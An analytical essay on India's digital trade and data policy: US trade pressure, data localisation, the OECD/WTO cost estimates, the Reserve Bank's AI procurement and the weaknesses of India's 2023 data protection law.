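The United States has much more leverage over India than Britain does, because it can threaten Indian exporters with tariffs. The two countries agreed a framework for the first phase of a trade deal in February 2026. The White House first announced that India would negotiate rules prohibiting customs duties on electronic transmissions. A revised fact sheet dropped the reference to customs duties and mentioned only "a robust set of bilateral digital trade rules", according to NewKerala's *US Revises India Trade Deal Factsheet, Drops Pulses Tariff Demand*. In *India-US trade deal*, Surabhi (2026) cites an Indian government source who said that the interim deal did not cover digital trade, which the countries would negotiate later.

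India had already made concessions on tax. It abolished a 2% levy on e-commerce in August 2024 and a 6% levy on digital advertising in early 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's search for digital sovereignty*. It did so by changing its own law, which shows a limit to Singh's focus on treaties. A country under pressure can stop using its policy space without giving it up in a treaty. The advantage is that a later government can bring the levies back if it is willing to face the American response.

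India and the United States were still discussing digital taxes, localisation and the regulation of online platforms in June, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India, US working to conclude trade agreement early* (2026) reported that the United States imposed an additional tariff on India in July after investigating 60 economies. In late November the two countries were still working on the first phase of their trade agreement because changes in American tariffs had reopened the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026).

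India has therefore made no binding digital commitment to the US so far, though not entirely because of Indian resolve. The Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India to conclude a trade agreement* (2026) attributes the repeated failures to reach a deal to tariffs and market access, so the digital rules may only be delayed until those disputes are resolved.

American officials also met several Indian ministries in November to discuss AI, intellectual property and the protection of regulatory data, according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026). An Indian official said the meetings were separate from the formal trade negotiations. The US regards these issues as trade barriers that India should address whether or not the two countries reach a deal. The trade economist Biswajit Dhar told the newspaper that informal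 talks often matter more than formal ones because they determine what the formal ones will focus on.

### Regional markets and open standards

Few developing countries could withstand this kind of pressure alone, and many lack the staff to judge what they are asked to sign. Singh argued in 2018 that they should get expertise from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, and the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, rather than from global forums where Northern interests shape it. He also saw room for cloud companies that serve regional markets, especially if governments give those markets some protection.

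However, a regional market needs common rules, and these also reduce countries' policy space. ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, finished negotiating a digital economy agreement in May 2026. George and Kishore report that it includes rules on trusted data flows and on equal treatment of digital products. A Vietnamese company could hardly serve Indonesia and Thailand without such rules. But an American or Chinese company with a subsidiary in the region may benefit from them too, which is a difficulty for Singh.

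Open standards, which are published technical specifications that any supplier can follow, raise fewer such conflicts. If a health ministry keeps its records in an open format and connects its software to AI models through a common interface, it can replace an American model with a Chinese or Indian one without rebuilding the whole system. It would still have to test the new model and retrain staff, and the standard would help little if there were no good alternative. But a credible threat to switch suppliers improves a small country's bargaining position, even if it never does. Trade agreements can help. In CETA, India and Britain promise to support open technical standards and make their electronic invoicing systems compatible.

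### What restrictions cost

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the WTO have estimated what different data rules would do to the world economy. Their results for policies adopted by every country at once are as follows:

| Policy | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad only with case-by-case approval | −4.5% | −8.5% |
| No rules on data transfers | nearly −1% | just over −2% |
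| Transfers allowed with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.6% |
| No localisation requirements | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| Local storage and a ban on transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.5% | nearly −1% |

Low- and lower-middle-income countries would benefit most from open rules with safeguards, which could raise their GDP by more than 4%. Removing localisation requirements could add more than 1% to GDP in low-income countries. High-income countries would lose the most if finance, telecoms and IT services had to store data locally and could not transfer it abroad. But if these figures are roughly right, the countries Singh wants to protect still have a strong reason to want open rules with safeguards.

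The estimates come from a model of world trade with 2017 data, in which data rules can affect the economy in three ways. Restrictions make exporting more expensive, safeguards make customers more willing to buy, and localisation makes data management more expensive. The OECD and WTO estimated the trade costs from actual trade flows, but relied on their business survey for the effects on trust and data management. Only 85 businesses answered it in full, and about a third could not say what transfer rules cost them. The two organisations present the results as illustrative rather than precise.

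None of the three channels includes the gains that Singh expects. The paper lists industrial policy among the reasons why governments restrict data, but in its model a domestic company can't learn from data that a foreign platform would otherwise have kept, and no country captures monopoly profits that used to go abroad. About 70% of the businesses surveyed doubted that local storage helps with aims such as domestic innovation, or were unsure whether it does. That is weak evidence against Singh, because existing companies are not the ones he expects to benefit.

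The same problem affects a finding by Sun and Trefler (2023), which the OECD and WTO cite. Using AI increases an app's foreign users tenfold, but the increase is only about half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. An economist would normally count the users that the app fails to gain there as a loss. Singh might see them as potential customers for a domestic app, though only if someone builds one they want to use.

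The estimates indicate how large a gain his supporters would need to show. India's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year, so if its loss from restrictions in finance, telecoms and IT matched the world average, domestic industry would have to gain about $20 billion a year to make up for it. India's loss could be below the average, since high-income countries lose the most. But India is a major exporter of business services, which are especially exposed. In the OECD and WTO's estimates, moving from a rule that allows data transfers with safeguards to one that requires case-by-case approval, the strictest kind of rule they consider, raises trade costs by 23% for business services and by less than 2% for computer equipment.

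The cheapest form of localisation requires companies to keep a copy of the data in the country but still lets them transfer it abroad. If every country adopted this rule, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. A local copy would also be enough for much of the data sharing that Singh wants, since a trustee needs access to Uber's records but does not need to stop Uber from sending them to California. A CPTPP-style clause on computing facilities could prohibit even a local-copy requirement, so India has more reason to refuse that clause than a carefully worded one on data flows.

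## Data localisation, national AI and the limits on state power

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process some kinds of data inside the country. Singh's side defends it both on economic grounds and as a condition for enforcing the law. IT for Change's policy brief *Data Localisation* makes both arguments. *Bringing data under the rule of law*, an essay for The Hindu that draws on the brief, makes the legal case most fully. It dates from 2018 or soon after, because it discusses the proposals of the Srikrishna committee, which drafted a data protection law for the government in July 2018. IT for Change republished the essay without a byline, but the argument closely matches Singh's.

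### Keeping data within reach of the law

Singh starts from the idea that a court or regulator can normally apply the law only to things it can reach. Police need records to prove a crime. A city needs commuting data, mostly held by companies like Uber, to plan its traffic. A government that wants companies to share community data must first be able to reach it. The state must also protect people's privacy, and Singh thinks it can mostly do this only for data within its reach. If a foreign company or government uses Indians' data to spy on them or manipulate an election, Indian law may offer no remedy.

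Singh wants only some data to be kept within the country. He thinks general information and knowledge should flow freely. Companies with small amounts of data could be exempt, and there should be exceptions for the data that software and outsourcing firms handle for clients. Treaties could let data move between countries that agree to apply the law of the place it came from. For everything else, he thinks the rule should depend on the kind of data. He lists military, banking, health, education and farm data, among others, but doesn't say which rule each should get, and most of the disagreement is about this. Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) instead distinguishes four types of localisation and finds some far more effective than others for the government's aims.

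Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, questions the first step. In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access". Prakash (2018) replied in *Why data localisation might lead to unchecked surveillance* that a law that can force a company to store data in India can also force it to hand over data stored elsewhere. The state would enforce either requirement by threatening to shut the company out of the Indian market.

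Later events partly support him. In 2021 the Reserve Bank stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new card customers in India because they had not complied, and it later lifted the bans. It could do this because it controls who may operate in India, and it could have used the same power to demand access. Similarly, the Delhi High Court could order SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume its service to Nayara because the subsidiary was in India, regardless of where the servers were.

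But this power has limits. Prakash concedes that the government could hardly block all of Google's services just because the company refused some police requests. Indian police often have to request data from American companies through a legal assistance treaty, which is slow. Keeping a copy on an Indian server does not get round this, because an American company remains subject to American law wherever it keeps its servers. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American agencies can demand data that Google or Amazon stores in India. Localisation is also a weak defence against foreign spies. Prakash cites leaked slides showing that the US National Security Agency collected 12.6 billion records of Indian calls and internet use in a single month.

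The CLOUD Act also gives foreign governments quicker access to data in the United States if they meet certain procedural and rule-of-law standards. Prakash wants India to negotiate such access, and the essay in The Hindu also favours treaties, so the two sides are closer on this than their rhetoric suggests. One clear advantage of a treaty over localisation is that India would have to improve its own safeguards to qualify.

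### The Reserve Bank and "AI Swaraj"

In April 2023, Singh applied the argument about control to AI in *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why*, a Hindustan Times essay written with Sharad Sharma. Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, the non-profit that helped to build IndiaStack. Singh and Sharma use the Modi government's word for self-reliance in the title, and also call for "AI Swaraj", using the independence movement's word for self-rule.

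Singh and Sharma give the example of the Reserve Bank, which wanted to use AI to help supervise banks and other lenders. It had shortlisted seven foreign firms: Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Deloitte, Ernst and Young, KPMG, McKinsey and PwC. They expected one of these firms to build the system and probably run it.

They worried that the firm would continually receive very sensitive financial data. Contracts usually stop a supplier only from taking away personal data, but anonymised data still reveals patterns that could give foreign investors an unfair advantage or help a hostile government do harm. They also worried that AI designed abroad and partly trained on foreign data would bring foreign assumptions into Indian supervision, and that once the bank depended on the system, it would find removing it nearly impossible.

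The point about patterns is the strongest, because knowing how India's banks get into trouble is valuable to a firm even if it never sees a customer's name. The point about foreign assumptions is plausible for a language model that reads inspection reports, but less so for a statistical model that the bank trains on Indian lenders' accounts.

Singh and Sharma want the bank to develop enough expertise to keep overall control, and divide the work among different outside consultants. They cite the European Central Bank, which kept a standing list of European and foreign companies and chose among them according to how sensitive each task was. This is a sensible way to buy technology, and it doesn't require the bank to exclude foreign companies. But they also say that India does not need foreign companies for this work, and mention that some foreign central banks hire Indian ones. If those central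 banks followed the same advice, the Indian companies would lose the business.

Three months after the essay, the Reserve Bank of India did divide the work. Its record of the award shows that it hired McKinsey's Indian company for one part, at 56.05 crore rupees, and Accenture's for the other, at 34.9 crore, a total of roughly $11 million over three years. Consultancy.in's *Reserve Bank of India selects McKinsey and Accenture for AI project* (2023) says the firms would advise on possible uses, design solutions and oversee the building work, which is a smaller role than running the system. The bank also had more expertise than the essay implies. Its supervision department was already building its own statistical models and a few machine-learning ones, according to The Wire's *RBI to Use AI for Regulatory Supervision*. But both contractors belong to foreign groups, and the award record does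 not show what data they could see or take away, which was the main worry.

The bank has since built ChiRAG, a generative AI tool for its own staff, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI embraces AI to tackle fraud and enhance efficiency*. In 2026 its deputy governor, Swaminathan J., warned of concentration risk in financial AI and said institutions using AI needed stronger capacity, Informist's *AI in Finance* reported. Singh and Sharma would probably agree with both points.

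Self-reliance is harder further down the supply chain. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* notes that the government built its own AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, to avoid depending on Amazon or Microsoft, but used 656 Nvidia chips to do so. The bank could now at least keep its data from a model's developer by running a downloadable model itself, an option that barely existed in April 2023.

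Newer models also create a dependence that in-house control can't remove. Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy think tank, worries about Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown flaws in software. If a foreign company knows of weaknesses in the software that Indian banks use, the banks' security depends partly on that company's goodwill, even if they never buy anything from it.

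Singh and Sharma do not discuss how a bank could challenge a Reserve Bank decision based on AI. Domestic control removes a foreign company's power over the system but leaves the Indian state's power unchanged.

### A mixed economy with rules

Singh's general answer to the danger of state control is that India need not copy China. In 2017 he contrasted the American model, which serves big business, with China's "state directed capitalism", which he considered extraordinarily successful. He saw a third model emerging in India and the European Union, a mixed economy in which the public sector does much more than in the US, but "in a rule-based manner, unlike in China".

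Rules of this kind would stop officials from rewarding or punishing companies at will, and a company could go to court if officials tried. The rules would do much less to protect a journalist whose messages the police want to read. *India's engagement with global trade regimes on cross-border data flows* describes China's approach as localisation combined with "unfettered state access" to the data. A democracy that adopts localisation therefore differs from China only as far as it limits that access, and a mixed economy can exist with or without such limits.

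Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* criticised India's draft data protection rules of January 2025 for letting the government decide which companies must localise which data. The final rules keep this power, which the government uses on the recommendations of a committee it appoints.

Singh's second safeguard is that the government should hold society's data as a trustee, as it does natural resources. Unlike an owner, a trustee has to act for the beneficiaries, so a ministry would not be allowed to, for example, give a city's traffic data to a favoured company. The courts would have to enforce this, and India has a precedent. In 2014 the Supreme Court cancelled nearly all the coal blocks that governments had allotted since 1993, because the allotments were arbitrary. But the remedy took two decades, and data would be harder to police than coal. A ministry can copy a dataset for a company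 without anyone outside noticing, and a court can't take back what the company has already learned from it.

### Whose national asset?

The Indian government's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 also compared data to coal, but used the comparison to argue that foreigners have no more claim to Indians' data than to an Indian coal mine. Kushang Mishra, in *Data as a national asset* (2024), objects that this language treats the interests of Indian companies as the interests of the nation. The government's Economic Survey for 2018-19, for instance, calls data a public good but says there is no reason to stop private companies from using it for profit.

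Mishra's main example is Reliance, the conglomerate whose chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said data colonisation was as bad as earlier colonisation. Its telecom business, Jio, had about 54% of India's broadband market. In 2020 Meta bought a tenth of Jio, and Reliance connected its shopping service to Meta's WhatsApp. An Indian company can campaign against data colonisation while dominating its own market and sharing the gains with one of the American companies it criticises.

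Mishra also repeats a criticism of iSPIRT by Privacy International, a British campaign group. Because volunteers at iSPIRT, a private body, developed IndiaStack, the usual laws on procurement and the right to information did not cover their work. The criticism is awkward for Singh, who treats IndiaStack as a model of public infrastructure and wrote the Reserve Bank essay with one of iSPIRT's founders.

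However, Indian businesses disagreed about localisation. Prakash reported in 2018 that Reliance and Airtel supported it, but so did Alibaba and the Walmart-controlled payments company PhonePe. The head of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, dissented from the Srikrishna committee because she feared that other countries would retaliate against Indian outsourcing firms. The government's 2019 data protection bill would have kept sensitive personal data in India. The government withdrew the bill in 2022 and dropped this requirement from the version it introduced in 2023. Mishra cites reports that it backed down because of a backlash from industry.

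Singh does not appear to have replied to Mishra. His proposals would bind Reliance as much as Google, since a community's rights over its data would apply to whoever collects it, and he wants to regulate any platform that is about to control a sector. But a government can call data a national asset without giving communities any rights over it, and India has no law that gives them such rights.

### The surveillance objection

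Prakash's most serious objection is that local copies make it easier for Indian agencies to spy on people while the country's privacy law is weak. The Hindu's *Data localisation is no solution* criticises the Srikrishna committee on similar grounds. The committee wanted data kept in India to help law enforcement, but left the procedural protections to a separate surveillance law that Parliament would have to pass. In its comments on the draft law, the digital-rights organisation SFLC.in said that state surveillance must itself be fully subject to the rule of law.

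The essay on the rule of law replies to this objection. Its author accepts that state agencies pose "great dangers" to privacy, and argues that only other parts of the state can restrain them. The courts and a data protection authority with constitutional status should do this. In India, bodies such as the Election Commission have this status, and a government can't abolish them with an ordinary law. Such an authority could in principle stop an agency from searching localised data without good reason.

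India has created something much weaker. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 set up a Data Protection Board by ordinary law, and the government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms. Three of the five people who select the chairperson are senior civil servants, according to Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. A member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the government. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, doubts that the Board will be independent.

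The Act also limits what the Board could do even if it were willing to challenge the government. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order, without approval from a judge or the Board. Other state bodies can process personal data without consent to provide benefits, services and licences. In *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, Chakravarty (2026) describes this part of the law as a structural gap. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may interfere with it only by law and in proportion to a legitimate aim. A citizen can still rely on that judgment against an exempt agency, but must first find out about the surveillance. The government can also order a company to hand over information and, on security grounds, forbid it to tell the person concerned.

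Most of the law is not yet in force. The rules on consent, security, state processing and transfers abroad take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. The provisions on the Board took effect in November 2025, but the ministry did not invite applications for its chairperson and four members until May 2026. It had still not made the appointments by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Chaudhary (2026) pointed out in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were meanwhile referring litigants to the Board.

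The vacancies also delay the privacy safeguard that Singh hoped to build into public systems for personal data. The law provides for consent managers, companies that let people give, review and withdraw permission to use their data. Verma (2026) explains in *DPDP Dilemma* that these companies have been able to apply to the Board for registration since 13 November, though the Board had no members to consider their applications. Even when the system works, it will restrain companies much more than agencies that can act without consent.

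The courts are therefore the only part of the essay's reply that is working. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a challenge to the Act, and listed it for 17 November with several pending cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). The petitioners are media companies that object that the Act has no exemption for journalism. Some have links to Ambani and to Gautam Adani, another billionaire industrialist, as Roy and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. A farmer whose records a state agency has misused could also bring a case, but would find it much harder to pay for.

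Prakash would rely less on institutions. He recommends decentralised services with built-in encryption, which make mass surveillance difficult whoever is in government. If only the user holds the key, an agency gains little from having the server in India. But a court with a good reason to see the data can't read it either, so this protection conflicts with the demand that data stay within reach of the law.
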